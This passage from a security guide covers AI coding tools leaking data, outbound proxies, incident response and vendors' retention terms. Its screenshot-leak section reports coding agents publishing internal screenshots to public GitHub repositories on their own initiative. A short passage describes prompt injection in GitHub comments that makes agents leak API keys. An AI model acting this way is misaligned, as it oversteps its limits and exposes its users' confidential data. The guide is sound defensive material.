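Independence here means that a harmless connection to a new host is no more likely than any other to follow a credential read. That is often untrue. An update may make a program contact a new server and log in again within the same minute. The correct formula uses the rate of the file signal among connections that have already set off the host signal:

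false alerts = *N* × *P(A)* × *P(B | A)*,

where *N* is the number of harmless connections, *A* is the host signal and *B* is the file signal. If *P(B | A)* is 20% instead of 1%, the team gets 10 false alerts a day. It can measure this rate by recording both signals for two weeks before turning on any alerts.

Requiring two signals before raising an alert also misses more real uploads. If the host signal catches 90% of them and the file signal catches 80%, requiring both catches 72%, again assuming independence. Weaker signals are better combined, but a triggered canary or a connection by an offline tool rarely has an innocent cause, so either should raise an alert on its own.

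### The false alarm over local-mcp

An OSV database entry shows how several suspicious signs can lead to the wrong conclusion. The npm package local-mcp lets agents use a Mac's mail, calendar, messages and other applications. On 20 May 2026, OSV published an Amazon Inspector report calling the package malicious. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-4601* (2026), the package downloaded a program from an address at the hosting company Railway and ran it. It also read environment variables, the home folder's location and the operating system type, and sent data to the same host.

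OSV withdrew the report six days later. The entry gives no reason, but the likely one is a faulty batch of detections. OSV withdrew 157 Amazon reports that day, according to Gooding's *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives Hit npm and PyPI*. OpenSourceMalware's Paul McCarty says Amazon's team blamed new detection rules that were too sensitive.

No source names local-mcp as part of the batch, but the evidence suggests it was. OSV's *MAL-2026-4602* (2026) shows that OSV withdrew a similar report on a package called lokal-mcp 29 seconds later. The local-mcp entry is also in a folder for withdrawn reports, which GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes as holding advisories that turned out to be wrong. The May report was therefore probably a false alarm, though not certainly, because McCarty found that between eight and 15 of the 157 packages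 were malware.

Amazon's scanner probably described the package's behaviour correctly. In the description reproduced in Socket's *local-mcp*, the maker promises that "your data never leaves your machine" but also discloses telemetry. The package sends its version, a scrambled machine identifier and counts of tool calls, and the maker names Railway as a hosting provider. A harmless installer also has to check the operating system to download the right program. These signs tend to occur together in harmless software, so adding them up as if they were independent exaggerates the suspicion.

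The maker's promise is still too broad, and a user who wants no telemetry should turn it off or block it. A later version, 3.0.340, may need to be judged separately. Amazon flagged it in July, and OSV added it to the entry but left the entry withdrawn. Socket also lists that version as malware, though neither listing explains what is wrong with it. Anyone who ran it should treat the warning as unresolved and check their records.

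According to Gooding, the faulty reports caused failed builds and emergency investigations elsewhere. Amazon had flagged a release of FastAPI, a popular Python framework for web services, because it added an undocumented optional dependency, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026). It is unclear how much people had checked beforehand. AWS says it combines automated detection with analyst review, while daily.dev, summarising Gooding's article, reports that the findings entered OSV without human validation.

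An older Chainguard analysis found that the scanners used for PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, caught 59% of malicious packages but also flagged a third of popular ones, according to Dark Reading's *One-Third of Popular PyPI Packages Mistakenly Flagged as Malicious*.

Correct reports may also come too late. After attackers published malicious code in LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes later, and PyPI quarantined the code 2 hours and 32 minutes after publication. PyPI (2026) estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically, so many machines could have received the code before any database listed it. During those hours, only local limits and records help.

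A sensible response to a new malware report is to cut the tool's network access and compare its records with the behaviour described. Pausing a tool for a day does little harm if the report is wrong. Wiping the machine is much more disruptive, so it should wait for better evidence unless the records show that the tool could read valuable keys.

### Blocking with an outbound proxy

Alerts come after data has left, whereas an outbound proxy with an allow-list can refuse the connection. It works in these steps:

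1. A firewall blocks the tool's direct connections, so the tool can reach only the proxy.
2. The tool asks the proxy to connect it to a named host, such as `api.github.com`.
3. The proxy compares the name with the tool's allow-list.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its address and passes the encrypted traffic through. Otherwise it refuses and records the attempt.

The tool doesn't need to look up domain names itself, so the firewall can block its lookups too. This stops the tool from sending out data hidden in the names.

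Squid, a widely used open-source proxy, can enforce the list for the bug-report tool with three lines:

```
acl bug_tool_hosts dstdomain api.github.com
http_access allow bug_tool_hosts
http_access deny all
```

Squid applies the first rule that matches, so these lines belong after the port checks in its standard configuration and before any broader permission. Tools that share the proxy each need their own port or login, or they will all get the same list.

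The list should name exact hosts, because anyone can rent an address under a hosting company's shared domain, such as Railway's or the `run.app` domain used by Google's Cloud Run. A rule allowing all of `run.app` would have let mcp-server-pg send its data. Even exact names don't fully protect against uploads if the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, because some large hosting networks let a program ask for one site and then reach another inside the encrypted connection.

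A new list of allowed hosts usually breaks something, so the user can run the proxy in recording mode for a week, then review each host before adding it.

### How screenshots leaked through GitHub

A permitted destination can still receive data that should never go there. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, described more than 13,000 internal screenshots on public GitHub pages. They came from developers at over 300 organisations, or 343 according to the headline *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026). Glow is the only source for these counts.

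In each case Glow investigated, a developer had asked a coding agent to show that a visual change worked, and reviewers wanted before-and-after pictures. GitHub lets people attach images in a web browser, but the agents worked from the command line and found no way to add images to a private review page. Instead, the agents put the pictures in a public repository, where anyone could see them.

Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and a small game. The agent concluded that GitHub couldn't display images from the private repository in the review, so it created a public repository for the two screenshots. No attacker had interfered, and the agent had done what the developer asked.

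Third-party tools and skills spread the practice. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers ran gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, the agent had found gitshot by itself. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months before release. Another company's screenshots exposed a utility's billing records.

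Most of the alert rules would not have triggered, because the developers' machines already contacted GitHub every day, the agents hadn't opened any credential files, and a few screenshots don't make an unusually large upload. Text scanners don't read images. In 93% of the cases, the repository was in an employee's personal account, which a company's GitHub audit doesn't cover.

A stricter control must check the account and the action as well as the host. A decrypting proxy can block requests that create public repositories, and a token without permission to create repositories also prevents the agent from creating them. Companies with centrally managed GitHub accounts can have their proxy add a label to each request so that GitHub refuses other accounts. The agent still needs a safe place to put the pictures, or it may look for another way around the restriction.

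Attackers can use a permitted service in the same way. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how attackers hide instructions in GitHub titles and comments to make agents there leak API keys. GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen keys, so the attacker doesn't need an outside server.

### What monitoring costs

Records of name lookups can reveal an employee's illness or job search, and a decrypting proxy can record private messages. An employer should therefore monitor the tools' own accounts or containers and leave personal browsing alone. It should also tell staff what it records and who can read it. In the European Union, these records usually count as personal data, so the employer needs a legal basis for keeping them.

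The logs can themselves expose secrets, because decrypted requests contain login tokens and process-start records may include passwords typed in a command. The proxy should remove login headers before saving anything. For most connections, it is enough to keep the time, program, destination and size, and to save the contents only for a short investigation. The monitored tools must not be able to read or change the logs.

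Programs that reject the proxy's certificate will stop working unless the user exempts them from decryption. mitmproxy keeps its certificate authority's private key in `~/.mitmproxy` by default. Anyone who copied that key could impersonate any website to the machines that trust the authority, so the folder belongs on the deny list.

People stop reading alerts if nearly all of them are false. The team should count how many alerts each rule produces and how many are real, then narrow or drop the rules that produce mostly false ones. A small team may do better with the offline rule, a few canary keys and an allow-list than with a large monitoring system that nobody checks.

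### What to do after a confirmed upload

The order matters because a stolen key may be in use within minutes.

1. **Cut access.** Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it running, since shutting it down erases evidence in memory. Stop the tool and make sure the agent doesn't restart it. If a valuable key may have left, cancel it at once from another computer. If the data is on a public page, save a copy of the page and its access records, then make it private.

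2. **Keep evidence.** Copy the connection, process and file records, the agent's transcript, and the exact version of the tool with its settings. Do this before uninstalling anything, because the public copy may disappear, as postmark-mcp did. Write down when the upload started, where it went and how large it was.

3. **Replace credentials.** Unless file records show exactly what the tool opened, assume that it took every key it could reach. OSV's *MAL-2026-3448*, on a malicious MCP package, advises replacing all keys from a different computer, because malware could steal the new ones too. Cancel the old keys as well as creating new ones, and sign out of all sessions, since a stolen browser cookie can outlast a password change. Then check the accounts for logins, tokens and SSH keys that nobody recognises. If malicious code ran outside a sandbox, reinstall the system before using the machine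 again.

4. **Look for other victims.** Search the connection records of other machines for the same destination. After finding a malicious MCP server that ran commands for an attacker, Checkmarx published the address it used and advised companies to block it and search their logs for it.

5. **Ask for deletion.** Send the recipient the time, account, destination and size of the upload. Ask it to delete the data, including copies held by its contractors, and to confirm this in writing. For public screenshots, Glow advises removing every copy, asking anyone who has one to do the same, and replacing any password or key that is readable in the pictures. A thief won't honour such a request, so deletion never replaces the earlier steps.

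If the upload contained other people's personal data, a company may also have to report it. Under the EU's data-protection law, it normally has 72 hours from discovering the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company can report what it knows by then and later add the recipient's answer about deletion.

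## How do vendors' retention policies change the risk?

Once a file has left the machine, the harm depends partly on how long the recipient keeps it. A company that keeps a contract for five years can lose it in a break-in a year after receiving it, which deleting it after 30 days would prevent. A shorter retention period limits later harm but doesn't reduce how much the program sends, and some vendors' privacy settings make it hard to tell whether they limit retention or what is sent.

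### Sending, keeping, training and sharing

A user should check the privacy policy to learn what the program sends, how long the recipient keeps it, whether anyone trains models on it, and who else receives it. A single setting usually changes only one of these. Grok Build, the xAI coding agent that uploaded whole repositories, had several controls that users could easily confuse.

| Control in Grok Build | What it changed | What it left alone |
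|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model", turned off | Whether xAI could train on the data | Uploads and storage |
| `/privacy` command | Whether xAI kept the data | What the program sent |
| `disable_codebase_upload` | Whether the program sent the repository | The files it sent to the model |
| Zero data retention, for enterprise teams and API customers | Whether xAI stored code and session records | The prompts and files the model needed |

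None of these controls determines who else receives data. The researcher who captured the uploads, cereblab, also recorded requests from Grok Build to Mixpanel, a company that analyses how people use software.

The training opt-out applied only to future data, according to cereblab. Deleting a stored file doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so a user who objects to training should change the setting before the first session.

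xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and also calls itself SpaceXAI, defended its record in a statement that Willison quotes. It said that when users had disabled data upload, "this choice was respected". That may be true of the setting in the configuration file, but The Hacker News points out that most developers would have reached for "Improve the model" instead. The company also acknowledged that it had kept data by default for users without zero data retention during the early beta. Gergely reads its first reply as blaming those users for not running a command that xAI had never told them about.

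### Did xAI delete the uploads?

Elon Musk promised on 13 July 2026 that xAI would delete all user data uploaded before then. Two days later, Willison quoted a statement in which one sentence begins "With all retained data deleted", but a later one says the company is still deleting the data.

The Hacker News reports that xAI described its `/privacy` command as turning off retention and deleting previously synced data. According to Noqta, one user ran the command, queried xAI's storage service more than 24 hours later, and found all 143 archives from their machine still there. This is a second-hand account of one person's test, and xAI had given no deadline for deletion, so the archives may have been deleted later.

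On 14 July cereblab said the deletion had not yet been confirmed as complete, and The Next Web reported that no independent audit had confirmed it. CyberInsider reported that the company had not disclosed how long it stored the data or whether it would notify the people affected. There seems to have been no public confirmation by early December 2026. Anyone who used the affected version should therefore replace every key it could have uploaded. This would be sensible even if the deletion were confirmed, because someone could have copied the keys before the deletion.

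### What the larger vendors promise

Retention terms depend on the user's plan as well as the program. For example, OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* lists Codex as part of every ChatGPT plan, from Free to Enterprise, so two people can run the same program under different terms.

| Product and plan | Default | Stricter option | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, personal | Kept 5 years if the user allows training, 30 days if not | Turn training off | May 2026 |
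| Claude Code, business | Kept 30 days; no training unless the customer agrees | Zero data retention for approved accounts | May and November 2026 |
| Codex, personal | Separate training settings for ChatGPT and for full Codex environments | Turn both off | Undated |
| Codex, business and API | No training unless the customer agrees | Qualifying organisations set the period; zero data retention for eligible API customers | August 2026 for zero data retention |
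| Cursor, Privacy Mode off | Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and train on them | Turn Privacy Mode on | September 2026 |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode on | No training by Cursor; zero-retention agreements with model providers | Avoid models marked as exceptions | June and September 2026 |
| Grok Build, personal | Retention off since 12 July 2026; previously on | None needed for retention | July 2026 |
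| Grok Build, zero data retention | No code or session records stored | None | July 2026 |

The Claude Code retention periods come from Anthropic's *Data usage*. On a personal plan, Anthropic keeps data about 61 times as long if the user allows training. A user can also create a longer-lived copy without changing any setting. The `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. If a user agrees to share a transcript after a satisfaction survey, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. Claude Code removes known key patterns from that transcript before sending it, but does not remove source code or file contents.

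Business customers should also check the records their own administrators can retrieve, which may be kept for much longer than the 30-day figure suggests. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of December 2026, transcripts of local Claude Code sessions available through its Compliance API are stored for six years unless the organisation sets a shorter period.

Claude Code also keeps transcripts on the user's own disk for 30 days by default. Shortening that period with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting leaves less for a third-party tool to find.

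OpenAI's training settings can mislead users much as Grok Build's can. OpenAI says that changing the training setting in ChatGPT doesn't affect the one for full Codex environments, so a personal user has to check both. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says qualifying organisations can choose how long OpenAI keeps their data.

Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for teams, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, and an administrator can stop members from turning it off. Individuals should check the setting themselves. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says requests made with a user's own API key still pass through Cursor's servers, because Cursor assembles the final prompt there.

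### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention is a vendor's commitment not to store inputs and outputs after it has handled a request. The vendor still receives the data and processes it in memory, and the commitment usually has exceptions. For Anthropic's API, these were the main ones in December 2026:

| What the customer uses | What Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|
| Batch processing | Data for 29 days |
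| Code execution on Anthropic's servers | Container data for up to 30 days |
| Files API | Files until someone deletes them or they expire |
| MCP connector or skills through the API | Data under the standard policy |
| The most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 | Prompts and outputs for 30 days, unless the customer has special approval |
| Any session that its safety systems flag | Inputs and outputs for up to 2 years |

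Anthropic may also keep data when the law requires it. The commitment doesn't cover third-party tools, so a tool's maker can keep whatever it receives under its own policy.

The MCP connector links Anthropic's servers directly to a remote MCP server. Text from a local server, such as the document converter, instead reaches the model in an ordinary prompt. Zero data retention should cover that prompt, but it wouldn't cover a copy that the converter sent to its maker.

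Anthropic tells customers with zero data retention not to rely on the API to block features excluded from that arrangement, so a customer can use one without noticing. These customers should check their tools' settings for such features. Under Anthropic's separate, stricter arrangement for US health data, the API rejects most requests that use an excluded feature.

Zero data retention also depends on the account. Anthropic offers it for Claude Code only to qualified Enterprise accounts or, under a separate arrangement, through a business's API keys. If a developer signs in with a personal account, the company's arrangement doesn't cover that session. The managed settings `forceLoginMethod` and `forceLoginOrgUUID` can require claude.ai logins to use the company's organisation.

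### The dispute over keeping data for safety

A vendor can narrow what zero data retention covers when it releases a new model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for most customers with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the model's safeguards. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for example after a safety system flags something, and a log that the reviewers can't change records each access.

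That is a reasonable argument for some retention, but retention also burdens customers who have done nothing wrong. Many companies in regulated industries told Anthropic that they found it hard to use models that required retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) describes a compromise in which the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse it and report suspicious patterns to the customer. Anthropic planned to phase this in from fall 2026 and offered eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models in the meantime.

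Under this arrangement, a break-in at Anthropic would expose less. But the customer's cloud account holds a large collection of prompts, so the credentials in `~/.aws` or a similar folder become more valuable to a thief. The customer also has to set and enforce a deletion date.

OpenAI took a different approach in August, when *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which the company says can strengthen safeguards across several interactions while remaining compatible with zero data retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not check this until OpenAI published the technical details, which it planned to do in September. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

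Courts can override a deletion schedule too. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT records it would otherwise have deleted. The order didn't apply to API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored records to preserve. A promise to delete within 30 days protects customers less than zero retention does, because a court can suspend the deletion while the data still exists.

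### Terms and owners change

A vendor can change its retention policy after data has left the agent's environment. Cursor changed its terms several times in the summer of 2026, while SpaceX was buying the company.

In June, Cursor added an exception to its Privacy Mode terms. If a prompt triggers an abuse detector, a model provider may store the data for investigation and delete it under its own policy. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded in July that Cursor had replaced the names of three companies that run models for it with a general statement that such providers may temporarily access inputs and outputs. The July version also added SpaceXAI to the providers whose retention policies users should review. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows Cursor added Meta on 3 September.

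Cursor also changed its terms on indexing, in which it uploads a codebase in small pieces so that its software can search the code. The June terms promised that Cursor would not keep the readable code after each request, though it might keep file names and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reports that Cursor removed this explanation on 29 August. Machine-written summaries are weak evidence for a policy's exact meaning, and the removal doesn't show that Cursor began keeping readable code. But users lost a specific promise. Someone with confidential code can leave indexing off until Cursor states in writing whether it keeps readable code.

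A takeover can also change who has access to stored data. Penn (2026), in *Warning*, compared the two companies' terms in June and found Cursor's much stronger for customers without an enterprise plan. Penn, who is not a lawyer, advised those with private data to leave Cursor and request deletion before the sale closed. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal investigation in the weeks before SpaceX introduced its agent Grok Bot in August. The investigation shows why a customer might want old data deleted before a sale, though it doesn't establish that any data was transferred.

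After Cursor's sale to SpaceX, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company wasn't confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. Customers can apply the same reasoning to retention promises, which depend on the company that makes them. A short retention period leaves less data for a new owner to inherit.

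### Smaller tool makers

Small companies can offer clear terms too. The maker of the code editor Zed states in its contract that it and its AI providers won't retain or use customer data to improve or train their products unless the customer opts in. Read narrowly, this only limits retention for product improvement and training, so it might not rule out keeping data to investigate a crash. Zed separately refers to zero data retention with its AI providers. If a customer uses their own API key or an outside agent, the provider's terms apply instead.

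If a tool advertised as working locally sends telemetry, as local-mcp does, the user should ask how long its maker keeps that data. Even counts of tool calls can reveal when someone works and which applications they use.

A program may not offer a choice that its policy describes. In February 2026, a user of Google's coding program Antigravity complained on the company's forum that the terms described a setting to opt out of training, but the application had only a telemetry switch. The user wrote that five days after making a formal privacy request, they had received only automated replies (*Urgent*, 2026). This is one person's complaint, and Google may have added the setting since. It makes sense to check that a promised setting exists before opening private files, since checking takes only a minute.

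A user can check whether a smaller maker's tool follows its policy by running the canary test during the trial. If the policy mentions only usage statistics but the traffic contains a document's text, the user should reject the tool, no matter how short the stated retention period is.

### How much data builds up

Two simple models show what retention changes. The numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

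Suppose a tool uploads *u* megabytes a day, and the recipient deletes each upload after *T* days. Once the tool has run for at least *T* days, the recipient holds

*S* = *uT*.

If a tool uploads 50 MB a day, a vendor that keeps data for 30 days holds 1.5 GB, and one that keeps it for five years holds about 91 GB. An attacker who breaks in once can copy up to whatever the vendor holds at that time. An attacker who keeps access for five years can copy about 91 GB under either policy, because the same amount of data arrives.

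Sending less data reduces the amount stored, just as a shorter retention period does. If the user limits the tool's file access so that it uploads only 5 MB a day, the amount stored over five years falls to about 9 GB. One large upload can also exceed months of ordinary use. The interrupted Grok Build test sent about as much data as this tool would in 110 days.

The model assumes every megabyte is new. A coding agent may send the same file many times, so the number of distinct files grows more slowly than the total. The model also assumes the recipient deletes everything on time, including backups.

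### How long a stored secret stays useful

The other model concerns a password or key in the uploaded data. Let *V* be the time until the secret stops working and *R* the time the recipient will keep it. Someone who breaks into the recipient's storage can find a working secret there for

*L* = min(*V*, *R*).

| Secret in the upload | Time until it stops working | Useful period with 30-day retention | Useful period with 5-year retention |
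|---|---|---|---|
| Token for one task | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Token with 90 days left | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Key with no expiry date | No limit | 30 days | 5 years |
| Key that the user cancels after a day | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |

If someone copies the secret before the recipient deletes it, *R* no longer matters, and the copy works for all of *V*. Retention therefore matters most for keys that don't expire and hardly at all for short-lived tokens. A user who discovers an upload can reduce *V* to zero by cancelling the key, without the recipient's help.

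For a private document, such as a medical letter, *V* is effectively unlimited, so only the recipient's retention period limits the exposure. Restricting file access therefore matters more for personal files than for short-lived tokens, although security guides usually focus more on credentials.

### What a short period can and can't reduce

Short retention reduces the harm from a later break-in, court order, dishonest new employee, takeover or change of terms, because the vendor can't disclose data it has already deleted. If a vendor deletes files after 30 days, these events could still expose a file uploaded last week, but not one uploaded last year.

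A short retention period doesn't prevent theft in transit or on arrival, and it doesn't apply to copies held by others. The maker of a file converter might delete a contract on time while its crash-reporting company keeps the same text for a year. The user then has to identify all the recipients and assume the longest retention period among them.

Retention terms help in choosing among honest vendors, but not in identifying them. A malicious recipient has no reason to follow any policy, so a retention promise from the developer of postmark-mcp would have been worthless.

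### Can anyone check a deletion?

An outsider can sometimes prove that a company still has data, as the Grok Build user with 143 archives did, but it is much harder to prove that every copy is gone. Copies may remain in backups, error logs, employees' test folders and contractors' systems, and an empty listing rules out only one of those places.

A canary credential has the same limit. If a user puts a fake AWS key in a test upload and somebody tries it after the deletion date, that shows someone made or kept a copy. If nobody ever tries the key, the recipient may have deleted it or kept it without using it.

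An auditor with access to the vendor's systems can test whether the vendor deletes data, for example by placing marked records in the live system, waiting until the deletion date, and then searching the databases, logs and backups for them. This tests the normal process on a sample, so it could still miss a copy that an engineer made by hand. An audit that checks only whether the vendor has a written deletion policy provides much weaker evidence.

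The law limits how long vendors can keep some data but seldom sets a fixed period. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, lets companies keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. People can ask a company to erase their data, and the company must normally answer within a month. A company that handles personal data for a customer must delete or return it at the end of the service and allow audits. These duties have exceptions, such as when another law requires the company to keep records. They also don't cover source code or server keys that contain no personal data.

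A contract can cover that material as well. It can set a deadline, name the contractors and give the customer a right to audit. The vendor has a reason to comply because the customer can claim damages for a breach. Most individuals can't negotiate such terms, and Axios noted that even after xAI's public promise, it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion themselves. Unless they prevent the upload, they have to trust the vendor to delete their data.

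### Clauses to look for

A user can check a vendor's policy for the points in this table before deciding what a tool may access. If the policy omits a point or is vague about it, the user should make the technical limits stricter.

| Clause | Useful wording | What to do if it is vague or missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool sends | Names the data and when the tool sends it, including error reports | Keep the network off until a traffic test shows what leaves |
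| Retention | Gives a number of days and covers logs and backups | Assume permanent storage; allow only files that could safely stay there |
| Training | No training by default, or an opt-out that exists in the program | Use only public or test files |
| Exceptions | Lists legal, abuse and safety exceptions, with a maximum period | Assume that staff may read any file and keep it for years |
| Other recipients | Names contractors and gives notice of new ones | Allow only the hosts the tool needs, and block analytics and crash-reporting hosts |
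| Deletion | Sets a deadline and includes contractors' copies | Give the tool short-lived tokens and replace them after use |
| Changes and takeovers | Promises notice and a chance to delete old data first | Review the terms at each update and request deletion before a sale closes |
| Scope | States which plans, accounts and features the terms cover | Block personal logins and turn off features that aren't covered |

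Suppose the document converter's policy says its maker may keep data "as long as necessary to improve our services". This wording sets no time limit, and improving a service may include training. If the converter works offline, the user can block its network access, and the maker will have nothing to retain. If it needs a server to read scanned pages, the user can put non-confidential scans in a separate input folder, allow the converter to connect only to the text-recognition host, and use another program for contracts and medical letters.
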